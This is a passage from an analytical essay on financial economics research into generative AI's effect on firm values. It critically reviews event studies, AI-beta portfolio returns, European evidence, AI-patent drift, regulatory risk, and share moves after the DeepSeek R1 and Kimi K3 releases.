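| Hourly wages | −0.5%, not significant | −1.4% | +1.8% |

Eisfeldt and colleagues report an overall wage decline of 0.6% in their introduction, but their detailed estimate is about 0.5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their wage evidence therefore depends on the split between core and supplemental tasks. Their evidence from job advertisements is firmer, and it gets stronger when they compare occupations within the same firm in the same month. This comparison rules out the possibility that the result arose only because exposed occupations were common in shrinking firms.

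One standard deviation more exposure at a firm was associated with an 11% decline in job advertisements for the most exposed third of occupations and a 0.6% decline in employment in those occupations. Both declines were much larger where exposure came only from core tasks.

Analysts raised their forecasts of long-term growth and of 2023 earnings per share, the latter by $0.11, or 2.6%, for each standard deviation of exposure. Actual gross profit (revenue minus the cost of goods sold) rose by 0.13 percentage points of assets per quarter in data that run to September 2024, compared with an average of 5.8%. Neither forecast nor actual revenue changed significantly, so Eisfeldt and colleagues infer that costs fell. The share-price effect was also about 75% larger for exposure that came only from core tasks. From these results and the fall in hiring, they conclude that investors were pricing in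 the replacement of labour.

### Weak points in the explanation

The revenue result doesn't establish that all the extra profit came from lower costs. For each standard deviation of exposure, forecast 2023 revenue rose by an estimated 4% or so of 2022 revenue, with a standard error of about 8%. Data this noisy could easily hide an increase in sales large enough to matter for share prices.

Something other than AI may also have lowered costs. In the winter of 2022–23, many technology companies, whose workforces are highly exposed, were cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Such cuts would also reduce job advertisements and raise profit forecasts without any change in sales. The comparison within firms addresses part of this objection, but a company that had hired too many programmers and recruiters would stop advertising for them first, even without ChatGPT.

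The timing of the revisions to profit forecasts fits this alternative fairly well. They were significant for 2023, when few firms had reorganised any work around chatbots, but not for 2024 or 2025, whereas savings from a new technology should normally grow as firms learn to use it. The revision to long-term growth points towards lasting gains, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

The changes in employment were also too small to have saved much money. The average firm in the sample had about 3,900 people in the most exposed occupations, so a 0.6% decline comes to roughly 24 jobs. Investors may have been right to expect larger savings later, but the savings in 2023 can't confirm that. Gross profit can also miss such savings, because many companies record office staff's pay under selling and administrative expenses, which aren't deducted when calculating gross profit.

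Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, raised the possibility that the exposure score makes a substitution effect easier to find. The score is based on whether ChatGPT would halve the time a task takes, and the tasks that pass this test may be the ones where ChatGPT is likely to replace labour. The rise in advertisements for occupations with mostly supplemental exposure is some evidence against this, since advertisements should have fallen for all exposed occupations if the score picked up only replaceable work.

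Dessaint's second objection is harder to answer. If replacing workers and helping them both raise profits, then exposure through supplemental tasks should raise a firm's value too. According to the regression, it lowers it. The estimated effect of exposure on the abnormal return is

0.380 − 1.937 × s

where s is the share of the firm's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks. Dessaint worked out the case of s = 1, which gives −1.55, and found it hard to understand why AI that helps workers would destroy value. No real firm is close to that extreme, since nine in ten have an s below 0.29. But the formula already reaches zero at about s = 0.20, and the median firm has 0.19. Taken literally, exposure raised value at only about half of the firms and lowered it at the rest.

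The regression gives the largest firms the most weight, so it may describe typical firms badly. Shareholders may gain little or nothing if workers whom AI makes more productive capture the gain in higher wages, as the 1.8% in the table suggests, or if competitors use the same tools and cut their prices. Neither effect easily explains a loss, so the negative core-task result may partly reflect other differences between the firms, such as their industry, because this regression doesn't compare firms within industries.

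Dessaint also pointed out that the paper contains little about what AI costs. Firms have to pay for the models, computing power, upkeep and mistakes, which all reduce the saving from each replaced hour of work.

In a talk published as the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert, who co-wrote the paper, said that exposed firms reduced hiring for their most exposed roles but may have increased it for new ones, and that most studies have so far found relatively small effects on employment. He also reported that by the end of 2024 more exposed firms were much more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job advertisements. This supports the exposure measure, since the firms that could use the technology did tend to adopt it, but it doesn't show that adoption had cut their costs.

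### Other news in the same fortnight

On November 30, the day of ChatGPT's release, US Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that interest-rate rises could slow as early as December, and the Nasdaq index jumped by more than 4%. On December 13, the government published lower inflation figures than forecasters had expected. On December 14, the last day of the window, the Federal Reserve announced a smaller rate rise than each of its previous four.

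Exposed firms tend to have higher q, less debt and fewer physical assets than other firms, and much of their value lies in distant profits. The Gordon formula implies that a fall in the discount rate, r, raises the prices of such firms most. The five-factor adjustment and the controls for firm characteristics remove part of this effect, and most of exposed firms' gain remains. But the adjustment relies on sensitivities from the previous six months, which may not have held exactly in December.

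The timing of the gain adds to the doubt. Eisfeldt and colleagues also report a one-week window, from November 29 to December 7, in which the long-short portfolio earned about 0.27% a day, or roughly 1.9% over seven trading days. The total was about 4.9% by December 14 and, in their three-week window, about 4.7% by December 21. So around three of the five percentage points came between December 8 and 14, when attention on Twitter was past its peak and the inflation and interest-rate news arrived. Investors may have needed a week or more to work out what ChatGPT meant for companies outside the technology industry, as the 2023 version of the paper suggests. Prices usually adjust much faster to simpler news, such as a dividend announcement.

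Single companies can also distort a value-weighted portfolio. Tesla, then worth about $390 billion, has one of the lowest exposure scores among large firms. Its shares fell about 13% over the window, for reasons that probably had little to do with chatbots, including large share sales by its chief executive, Elon Musk. If Tesla made up 8% of the Human portfolio, its fall would account for about one of the five points. Neither the factor adjustment nor the exclusion of technology sectors corrects for this. Giving every firm the same weight, or leaving out the largest firms one at a time, would show how much single firms affect the result.

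### No earlier trend and no reversal

Eisfeldt and colleagues checked whether the portfolio had already been rising. Its abnormal return over the ten trading days before the window and the ten after it averaged −0.07% a day, not significantly different from zero. A chart that starts three months before the release shows no steady trend either. It is therefore unlikely that the portfolio's gains just continued a slow shift towards exposed firms. These checks can't rule out interest-rate news or Tesla's fall as explanations, because both came in the same two weeks as ChatGPT's release.

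On the same quiet days, the portfolio's returns had a standard deviation of about 0.4% a day, which implies roughly 1.3% over 11 days. The 4.9% gain is more than three times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But those days may understate the portfolio's normal movement, because late November and late December are usually calm and 2022 was a volatile year for technology shares. A better benchmark would be how often the portfolio gained 5% over any 11 days that year.

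The gain also didn't reverse. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* reports that the portfolio had returned 9.4% by March 31, 2023. Much of the further rise came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, its next model. This makes it less likely that the December gain came from a brief burst of excited buying, which would probably have faded within weeks. But overoptimism can last for years, as it did with internet shares in the late 1990s, and a justified repricing caused by interest rates wouldn't reverse either. The portfolio's ordinary movements also add up to about 3% over three months, so a slow reversal of two or three points would be hard to see.

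### Beliefs in December 2022 and later events

Eisfeldt and Schubert checked whether the Artificial portfolio's relative gain of 4 to 5 points was a sensible size, given that ChatGPT was free and only a few days old in December 2022. They multiplied each occupation's employment by its average wage, its share of exposed tasks and an assumed 50% productivity gain. This gave about $1.4 trillion of potential value a year across the American economy. The portfolio's relative gain was worth some $400–500 billion. If the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by 5 percentage points, a permanent saving of $25 billion a year, less than 2% of the potential, would justify $500 billion. The gain was therefore not absurdly large, but the check is loose, since a gain five times as big would also have passed.

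Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate that analysts' forecast revisions would justify a 6.7% higher value for each standard deviation of exposure, about four times the 1.7% increase in share prices in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Investors may have reacted too little in those two weeks, or the analysts' revisions over the following months may have included news about GPT-4 and about cost cutting unrelated to AI.

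Paul Whelan, who discussed the paper at a 2025 conference in Hong Kong, asked whether the shock was lasting and whether it had changed firms' cash flows or investors' required returns. The forecasts suggest that cash flows changed, but they don't rule out a change in required returns too. Whelan thought the available data allow only limited conclusions about firm values and recommended studying more events, such as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

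Later model releases are harder to study this way because investors expect them. Eisfeldt and colleagues didn't repeat their event study for GPT-4, since its existence was widely known and only its abilities and exact release date were uncertain. Borri and colleagues get around part of this problem by pooling many releases. Firms with high AI betas beat those with low ones by 1.7% over five days around new models from the leading AI companies. Adjusting for the five factors and for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising) reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Borri and colleagues describe these results as similar to those of the ChatGPT study. Pooling many releases makes it less likely that other news caused the gap, but AI betas rank firms differently from task scores, so this doesn't replicate the finding about exposed workforces.

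Dessaint suggested using a country where ChatGPT wasn't available at its release as a control. Exposed firms there would have faced the same news about interest rates and inflation, though the comparison would be imperfect because investors could expect ChatGPT to arrive later. Italy allows a test in the other direction. Its regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, so exposed Italian firms should have lost value relative to similar firms elsewhere. But a few weeks without ChatGPT should reduce a firm's profits very little, so a large fall in their share prices would mean that investors feared a much longer ban or that something else was moving Italian shares.

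## Whether exposure predicts later returns, and why it might

Exposed firms' share prices jumped over about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and anyone who bought later paid the new price. Whether those shares then kept earning more than others is a separate question, and Borri and colleagues report the largest effect so far. They ranked American shares by AI beta, the sensitivity of a share's price to growth in measured AI use. The most sensitive fifth beat the least sensitive fifth by 60.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a week, which compounds to about 37% a year. They call this difference in returns the "AI premium", whatever its cause.

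### Two years of AI-beta portfolios

In each of 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 shares into fifths by their latest AI betas. They weighted the shares in each fifth by market value and held them for a week. Because the ranking comes before the return, this tests prediction. The weights in the AI factor use data from the whole period, but a plain average of the three usage series gave nearly the same spread, 58.5 basis points.

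The table gives average weekly returns in per cent, first after subtracting the risk-free interest rate and then after adjusting for the five Fama-French factors and momentum.

| Fifth by AI beta | Return above the safe rate | Adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.163 | −0.306 |
| Second | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| Third | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| Fourth | 0.279 | 0.064 |
| Highest | 0.441 | 0.220 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.604 | 0.526 |

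Unadjusted returns rise with each step up in exposure. After the adjustment, the middle three groups earned close to nothing extra, and almost 60% of the remaining gap between the highest and lowest groups comes from the lowest group's poor returns.

The estimate is imprecise because the record covers only two years. Borri and colleagues repeatedly redrew blocks of consecutive weeks at random, and 95% of the resulting averages lay between 24 and 97 basis points a week, equivalent to a gap of about 13% to 65% a year.

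Even so, the return was very large for the risk. The t-statistic of 2.85 implies that the weekly gap had a standard deviation of about 2.2%, or 16% a year, so the average yearly return was roughly twice its standard deviation. The long-run ratio for the American stock market is below one half. These returns are before trading costs, which could be considerable for a portfolio rebuilt every week.

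The spread also depends on firm size. When every share is weighted equally, it falls to 29.3 basis points, and after the factor and momentum adjustment it is 18.9, which is not statistically significant. Using New York Stock Exchange cut-offs for the groups, which small firms influence less, gives a spread of 46.1 basis points. Regressions on individual shares still found a positive relation between exposure and later returns after controlling for eight other characteristics, including size, recent returns and debt. The relation was about twice as strong when large firms had more weight.

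### Chip shares, model releases and heavy users

Technology shares did well in these two years, so AI beta might just be another way of picking them. To check, Borri and colleagues re-estimated the betas, controlling for how each share moves with a technology benchmark. The spread was 48.7 basis points with high-technology shares as the benchmark and 53.1 with a basket of AI and robotics funds. With chip shares, it fell to 35.0, significant only at the 10% level, and adjusting for the usual factors and momentum reduced it to an insignificant 26.0.

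A second version of the test kept the original ranking and measured how much of the portfolio's return the benchmarks' returns could explain. They explained very little, leaving between 52.6 and 60.3 basis points unexplained. The portfolio therefore didn't earn its return simply by holding chip shares, although AI beta was a useful ranking partly because it contained information that was also in chip prices.

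Comparing firms only with others in their industry gave a spread of 54.1 basis points. Controlling for Google searches about AI raised the spread to 69.1, and a portfolio of firms that often mention AI in their regulatory filings explained almost none of the spread.

Borri and colleagues measured their portfolio's returns around 29 model releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The portfolio gained about 3.5% from five trading days before a release to ten days after it, and part of the gain came before the release. It gained about 2% around 36 releases by other developers.

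When they left out the weeks with releases by the five leaders, the average spread fell from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points. If the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks, those weeks averaged about 1.3% and accounted for nearly three-fifths of the portfolio's total gain. If some releases fell in the same week, the average for release weeks was higher. When they also left out the other developers' release weeks, the spread was 33.1 basis points, significant at the 10% level.

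Borri and colleagues infer from the 34.3 basis points that a large part of the gap doesn't depend on surprises about AI. But chip makers' results, price cuts, large contracts and new usage figures also change investors' views of AI in weeks with no major release, and some of the run-up before releases falls in those weeks too. The 34.3 basis points are therefore better read as an upper limit on the part of the gap that release news doesn't explain.

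The researchers also use the usage data to build separate AI factors for different kinds of use. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models. The table shows the weekly spreads in basis points.

| Heavier or more advanced use | Spread | Lighter use | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 51.6 | Open-weight models | 23.0 |
| Established paying accounts | 44.5 | New accounts | 18.5 |
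| Seasoned users | 54.0 | Other users | 31.6 |
| Long prompts | 47.7 | Short prompts | 29.6 |

Borri and colleagues conclude that the premium is tied to intensive use of the most advanced models. All four comparisons point that way, but none is decisive. The spreads for closed and open-weight models differ by 28.6 basis points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 27 if the two estimates were independent. The portfolios probably overlap, which would reduce the standard error, so a direct test of the difference would be more informative than noting that one spread is significant and the other isn't.

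Sorting shares by their sensitivity to growth in requests where the model uses an outside tool gave a spread of only 2.4 basis points, compared with 46.1 for all other use. This goes against the pattern, because such requests are among the most demanding. They were rare for much of the period, so the low figure may just reflect poor data.

### Other countries and the ECB's study

Borri and colleagues repeated the exercise country by country. In developed markets outside the United States, the spread was 10.0 basis points a week, about 5% a year. In emerging markets it was 5.0 basis points and statistically insignificant, and among Chinese shares it was slightly negative, even when they built the AI factor only from Chinese use. They suggest AI matters more to share prices in countries whose firms are closer to the technology's leading edge.

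The evidence for that is weak. The developed and emerging figures each have a standard error of about 4 basis points, so the 5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The international portfolios weight firms equally, so the fairer American figure to compare them with is 29.3 basis points, not 60.4. That makes the American spread about three times the developed-market one, rather than six times.

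Steffensen's study for the ECB, published on November 12, 2026, used earnings calls to identify exposed European firms. According to EconoTimes, exposed firms' shares returned about 1.3 percentage points more per quarter than other firms' shares, or a little over 5 points a year. Exposed firms also had higher price-earnings ratios, and their bond spreads (the extra yield investors demand over safe bonds) were about 5 basis points lower.

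As EconoTimes reports it, the return result is an association between exposure and returns, which doesn't establish that an investor could have used one quarter's calls to pick the shares that would do better in the next. A rising share price can itself lead managers to talk about AI, so comparing calls and returns from the same quarter may reverse cause and effect. Classifying each firm by calls held before the quarter begins would remove this problem and make the result comparable with the AI-beta portfolios.

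The valuations are a clue to why the returns were higher. In the Gordon example, a share with a payout of 5, growth of 3% and a required return of 8% has a price of 100. If investors permanently required 5 points more to hold it, the price would halve to 50, and so would the price-earnings ratio. Exposed European firms have higher ratios, so a permanent premium of that size would fit only if investors expected their profits to grow more than 5 points a year faster for ever. It seems more plausible that investors became more optimistic during the period and bid the shares up.

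The evidence from bonds points the same way. Repayments are fixed, so lenders gain little from fast growth, and a lower spread mainly means that they see less risk of default or want less compensation for it. Buchetti and colleagues found that euro-area banks cut their estimates of default risk by about 5% for private borrowers in highly exposed industries. For a borrower with a 1% yearly chance of default, that is a fall to 0.95%. If lenders lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, the change is worth 3 basis points a year, close to the ECB's bond result, although the firms are different. Higher share prices and lower bond spreads mean cheaper finance for a company and lower expected returns for anyone buying its securities today, unless growth turns out better than investors now expect.

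### The drift after AI patents

The evidence goes back much further for firms that invent AI technology. *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues, 2023) uses three decades of American patent data. According to its figures, AI made up 5% of innovation in 1990 and makes up between 15% and 35% today. When the patent office granted an AI patent, share prices rose by an average of only 6.4 basis points per firm per day in the first week. Over roughly the next three years, firms with many AI patents earned abnormal returns of about 5% a year. Portfolios sorted in the same way by non-AI patents showed no reliable difference.

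Firms with many AI patents may differ from others in other ways, so Ahmadi and colleagues looked for variation that the firms hadn't chosen. They combined how exposed an industry's jobs were to AI before the sample began with how much research a firm did because of changes in tax credits. Given the same increase in its tax credit, a firm in an exposed industry should produce more AI patents than a firm in an unexposed one. Using only this variation, they again found a return gap of about 50 basis points a month.

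They also found that the patents made firms safer. A 10% increase in AI patents lowered the volatility of return on assets by about 7% and the volatility of share returns by about 2%, and both effects lasted at least five years. Profit rose by 0.7% of assets in the first year but not significantly after that.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore reject a risk premium as the explanation, since investors shouldn't earn extra for holding firms that have become safer. They think investors undervalue AI patents at first and take years to notice the lower risk. The lower risk could plausibly explain a drift of this size. A drift of 5% a year compounds to about 16% over three years, which is how much the price rises in the Gordon example if the required return falls from 8% to about 7.3%.

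The drift is a weaker guide to the present because Ahmadi and colleagues found no significant drift in the past five years. If investors had learned to value AI patents promptly, the grant-day reaction should have grown as the drift vanished, but it stayed small. Investors may now price an invention earlier, when the application becomes public or the firm announces the product, and a study of grant dates would not capture that. Five years may also be too short to detect a drift of this size. Either way, most of the evidence that investors react slowly comes from before ChatGPT.

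### Growth opportunities and regulation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) suggests that AI exposure can raise expected returns at some firms and lower them at others. Companies just starting to use AI resemble growth firms, whose value lies in future profits. Shen argues that investors accept lower returns on these companies because their shares gain when the technology matures. Companies already far advanced in AI are more likely to attract regulators, so investors want a higher return for bearing the risk of new rules.

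Shen measured exposure by the share of AI vocabulary in earnings calls and sorted firms into tenths for 2009 to 2024. When firms were weighted by market value, which gives large firms more influence, the most exposed tenth earned more than the least exposed. Factor models left between 66.6 and 99.1 basis points a month of that gap unexplained, depending on the model. When firms were weighted equally, which gives small firms far more influence, the most exposed tenth earned less. Shen interprets the large firms as advanced AI users worried about regulation and the small firms as beginners.

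The argument depends mostly on that step, and size is only a rough proxy for either group. From 2009 to 2024 the largest American technology companies grew enormously, and most of them talked a lot about AI. A value-weighted portfolio would have earned high returns from their growth even if investors had ignored regulation.

Shen's event studies address regulation more directly. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, highly exposed firms lost 1.84% relative to the least exposed, and the gap shrank when Shen left out large firms. After ChatGPT's release, exposed firms gained 1.49%, and this gap shrank when Shen left out small firms. The pattern fits the two channels, but shares also rallied in early November 2023 as investors came to expect lower interest rates, and that could have favoured unexposed firms. Checking whether large exposed firms gained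 when President Trump revoked the order in early 2025 would have been a useful second test.

Another test estimates the return investors require from analysts' profit forecasts and the current share price instead of past returns, much as the Gordon formula gives r once D, P and g are known. On four of five such measures, firms whose calls dwelt on AI opportunities had lower implied returns, while results for AI talk in general were mixed. This supports the opportunity channel, but the same result would appear if investors were more optimistic than analysts. Their optimism would raise the share price and lower the implied return, even if the return they required had not changed.

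### Risk, surprise or overpricing

Shares of firms exposed to generative AI may have earned more because investors demanded a higher return for holding them, because AI kept turning out better than investors expected, or because investors paid too much for them. Each explanation implies something different about current prices and future returns.

| Explanation | Valuation of exposed firms | Later returns |
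|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | Lower than their growth prospects alone would justify | Higher on average, with heavy losses when AI disappoints |
| Repeated good surprises | Higher, and later profits bear it out | No higher than for other shares of equal risk |
| Overpricing | Higher than later profits justify | Lower, as prices correct |

#### A premium for technology risk

Investors can demand extra return for AI risk only if they can tell which shares carry it, so the differences between firms have to last. This is doubtful for AI betas. On average, the estimates imply that the fifth of shares with the highest betas gains 6.2 percentage points more than the fifth with the lowest in a week when the AI factor is one standard deviation higher. If that difference lasted after the shares were sorted, the weekly return gap between the two groups would have a standard deviation of at least 6.2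 points. With equal weights, it was only about 1.6 points, so at most about a quarter of the estimated difference lasted into the following week. The rest was noise or had already faded.

The risk must also be one that investors can't remove by holding many shares. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a widely adopted technology carries this kind of risk because it affects everyone's wealth. An ECB blog post, summarised in Iceclog's *ECB Warns AI Stock Boom Could Bring a Painful Correction to Europe*, applies the same reasoning to AI. But in the model, prices first fall when the required return rises. Two years of high returns on exposed shares would have to follow such a fall or come from good news that outweighed it.

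Finally, for exposure to earn higher returns, exposed shares must do badly when losses hurt investors most. In theory, the premium could be positive or negative. Borri and colleagues cite Kogan and Papanikolaou, who showed in 2014 that a premium for technology risk arises whenever firms differ in their exposure to new technology. Kogan and Papanikolaou studied improvements in machinery and other capital goods, and inferred a negative premium. One reason is that when new machines become more productive, resources shift into investment, which leaves less for people to consume now. Shares that rise at such times work as insurance, so investors accept lower returns on them.

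Good news about future growth can have the opposite effect. People who like to learn early how their future will turn out feel better off when such news arrives. Shares that rise with it pay off when their owners need the money least, so they must offer a higher return.

Later work by Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman arrived at a negative premium through a different mechanism. In their account, inventors and their backers keep much of the gain from a new technology, while other households bear losses that they can't insure against. By the same logic, a programmer who fears losing work to AI might want shares that rise with AI use and accept a lower return on them. Borri and colleagues found a positive premium, and they point out that the AI factor is almost unrelated to the capital-goods shocks in the earlier studies. The findings therefore don't contradict each other, but the earlier studies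 also can't count as support for a positive AI premium.

Babina and co-authors offer more direct evidence of risk in a separate paper on AI and systematic risk, which found that firms' market betas rose as they invested more in AI. They attribute the rise to growth options. An AI team gives a firm the option to expand into new products, and the value of such options swings more with the economy than the value of established businesses does. Higher market betas would justify a higher return for bearing market risk, but they explain little of the AI-beta result. Borri and colleagues control for the market when they estimate the AI betas, and the market and other factors together account for only 8 of the 60 basis points. The effect also differs between kinds of firms. Ahmadi and colleagues found that inventing AI lowers both market-wide and firm-specific risk.

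The best evidence that investors expected a premium on exposed shares comes from options. Options cost more when traders expect larger price swings, and a formula by Martin and Wagner converts their prices into expected returns. Shen used it to estimate that, among S&P 500 firms, exposed shares had expected returns 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month higher than unexposed ones. In value-weighted portfolios, exposed shares returned 0.96 points a month more. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that investors expected between half and three-quarters of the premium they received. However, the formula assumes that investors want higher returns on more volatile shares, so it would show a premium for any group of volatile firms.

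The AI-beta spread is also so large that it is hard to explain as a risk premium. The fifth of shares with the lowest AI betas earned about 8% a year less than Treasury bills. That figure is too noisy to rule out a small positive return, but taken literally it means investors would pay 8% a year for insurance against rapid growth in AI use. A true risk premium of 5% a year, which would already be large, corresponds to about 10 basis points a week. The estimated spread of 60.4 basis points a week is 2.4 standard errors above that, so most of it probably came from something else.

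#### A run of good surprises

Surprises can explain the spread only if shares with high AI betas gained more from progress in AI, and if that progress was faster than investors had priced in. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew almost 1,400-fold in 27 months, from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter's own success, but few investors in early 2024 can have expected anything like it. The large gains in release weeks are consistent with investors raising their forecasts after each new model.

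Borri and colleagues subtract each usage series' average growth, so the AI factor averages zero by construction and can't show whether usage grew faster than expected over the whole period. It shows only which weeks were better than average. If average growth was itself higher than expected, the effect ends up in the portfolio's average return and looks like a premium.

If the true spread were zero, a t-statistic as large as 2.85 in either direction would turn up only about once in 200 samples. But economists study AI because it did well, which is the selection effect that Pástor and Veronesi warned of. If AI models had stopped improving in 2024, economists would probably not be writing about an AI premium. A long run of good news is normal for technologies that succeed, so the one-in-200 figure overstates the evidence for a lasting spread.

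The top and bottom fifths of firms by AI beta had nearly the same ratio of book to market value, and the difference was insignificant. If two years of good news had lifted only the shares with high AI betas, those shares should now look expensive. This is only weak evidence against the surprise explanation, because the betas change every week. A firm may spend only a few months in the top fifth, gain a few per cent and be replaced by another. Equal valuations would be hard to reconcile with a persistent premium on the same firms, which the surprise explanation doesn't require.

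#### Overpricing that will reverse

Stocks exposed to AI become overpriced only if some investors are too optimistic about AI and those who see the mistake can't or won't bet against it. Short selling is costly, and a short seller can run out of money before the price falls, so prices can keep rising for years. Exposure would then predict high returns in data that ended before the correction, but not in data covering the whole episode.

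The control for Google searches provides only slight evidence on this. If enthusiastic amateur investors had driven the spread, controlling for public interest in AI should have reduced it, but it rose. However, searches measure attention, and people may search for AI out of worry as much as enthusiasm. Professional investors, who hold most of the value in large firms, can also be wrong without searching for "artificial intelligence".

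Enthusiasm for AI alone doesn't explain the adjusted gap, since more than half of it comes from poor returns on the lowest fifth. If mispricing is the cause, investors must also have been too pessimistic about firms they expected AI to harm. That is possible, and it can be tested, because those shares should recover when the pessimism fades, even if the favoured ones don't fall.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, after Borri and colleagues' sample ended, but the fall alone can't show which explanation is right. Overpricing implies a correction, a risk premium exists because such losses sometimes happen, and a run of good surprises can end with a bad one. Later returns and profits are more informative. If the fall was a loss from risk, exposed shares should again earn more than others. If the earlier prices were too high, profits should turn out lower than those prices implied.

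The explanations can also be true together, and the ECB post calls its two accounts of technology booms complementary. A modest premium, three years of better-than-expected AI models and some overenthusiasm would together produce the same average return as any one of them alone.

#### How far two years of data can go

The AI-beta record is long enough to make a true gap of zero unlikely over those two years. But with a yearly standard deviation of 16%, distinguishing a lasting 5% premium from zero at two standard errors would take about 40 years of returns. Using monthly or daily data wouldn't shorten this, because the precision of an average return depends on the number of years covered.

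These explanations can be tested without waiting for future returns. Borri and colleagues hold each portfolio for one week, but the same rankings can be followed for much longer. If the shares that ranked highest in the summer of 2024 kept outperforming for two years, that would suggest a premium or slow recognition, as with the patents. If they outperformed for only a few weeks but kept their gains, investors probably reacted to news. If they later lost the whole gain, that would point to overpricing. Another test is whether the firms whose shares rose most in 2024 had earned more by 2026 than analysts initially forecast.

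## When exposure is a threat: suppliers, users and firms that AI may displace

A firm can be exposed to generative AI because AI developers buy from it, because it builds AI models, because AI could cut its costs, or because its customers could use AI instead of its product. The studies of share returns mostly treat exposure as one quantity and test whether firms with more of it did better. But the same news may raise one exposed firm's value and lower another's. The table gives the likely effect of two kinds of news, other things equal.

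| Where the firm stands | Example | AI becomes cheaper to run | AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells inputs to AI | Chip maker | Loses, unless use grows faster than the cost falls | Gains |
| Builds models | AI laboratory | Costs fall, but prices probably do too | Gains if the better model is its own, loses if it is a rival's |
| Uses AI | Bank | Gains | Gains |
| Sells something AI can replace | Call-centre firm | Loses | Loses |

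Workforce exposure scores can't distinguish users of AI from firms that AI may displace. Suppose an insurer and a call-centre firm each have sales of 100, wages of 60 and other costs of 30, so each earns 10. Their staff do similar work and their exposure scores are identical. An AI chatbot then cuts both wage bills by a fifth, or 12. If the insurer's customers keep paying the same premiums, its profit rises to 22. The call-centre firm's clients can buy the same chatbot themselves, so they demand a 15% cut in fees. Its sales fall to 85 and its costs to 78, leaving a profit of 7. Any fee cut above 12% leaves it worse off than before.

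The insurer is also at risk, since rivals with the same tools could force it to lower its premiums. Many large firms are exposed to AI in several ways at once. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power to AI developers, owns part of OpenAI, sells office software that AI might replace, and employs many programmers whose work AI could speed up.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how shares moved after two Chinese model releases 18 months apart. The comparison is a rough test of whether a firm's position matters. Both models were open-weight and nearly as capable as the best models of the time, but the news about costs differed.

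DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at about one twenty-seventh of the price per token. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Other analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, but in January investors had to consider that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

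Running a standard set of tests on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.8 times as much as on xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. Investors learned more from its release about how many firms can supply AI than about the cost of AI.

The table groups some of Taboga's results by the firms' main position and shows price changes in per cent, not adjusted for the market.

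| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Suppliers** | | |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| PHLX semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| **Mainly model builders** | | |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1 |
| **Model builders or their backers, with large other businesses** | | |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
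| Meta | 1.9 | −5.2 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Amazon | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Xiaomi | 0.7 | 3.9 |

The American market fell by the same amount both times, but different firms lost the most. In January 2025 suppliers of computing hardware had the largest losses. Meta, a large buyer of that hardware, gained, as one would expect if investors thought cheaper AI would lower its bills. In July 2026 two Chinese laboratories that sell models much like Moonshot's lost the most. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open model to accept images and video.

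Taboga infers that a firm's exposure depends more on its place in the value chain and what else it owns than on whether it is Chinese or publishes its models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run large AI laboratories, yet their shares fell only slightly or rose. They have customers, devices and computing centres that let them earn money from AI no matter who builds the best model.

Alibaba's small fall could mean that its other assets protected its AI business. The figures fit a simpler explanation almost as well: the AI business was only a small part of the company. If model-building accounts for 5% of a conglomerate's value, losing a third of that business would lower its share price by less than 2%. Telling the two explanations apart would require valuing each company's AI business separately.

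The windows are also very short. Taboga measured from the first day's closing price to the last day's, so the DeepSeek figures cover one trading day and the K3 figures two. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were already marking down chip shares and worrying about renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what the releases caused. The July losses at Zhipu and MiniMax are so much larger than those at other Chinese technology firms that general market news can't explain most of them. Nvidia's smaller fall that month could easily be unrelated to K3.

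Events after January 2025 went against the fear that had driven down chip shares. A supplier's sales depend on how many tasks people give to AI and how much computing power each task needs. If the computing power per task falls to a tenth, sales still grow as long as the number of tasks rises more than tenfold. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption.

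A good outcome later doesn't make the 17% fall a mistake. Investors on January 27 were pricing a range of possible outcomes, including one in which demand grew too slowly to make up for the saving.

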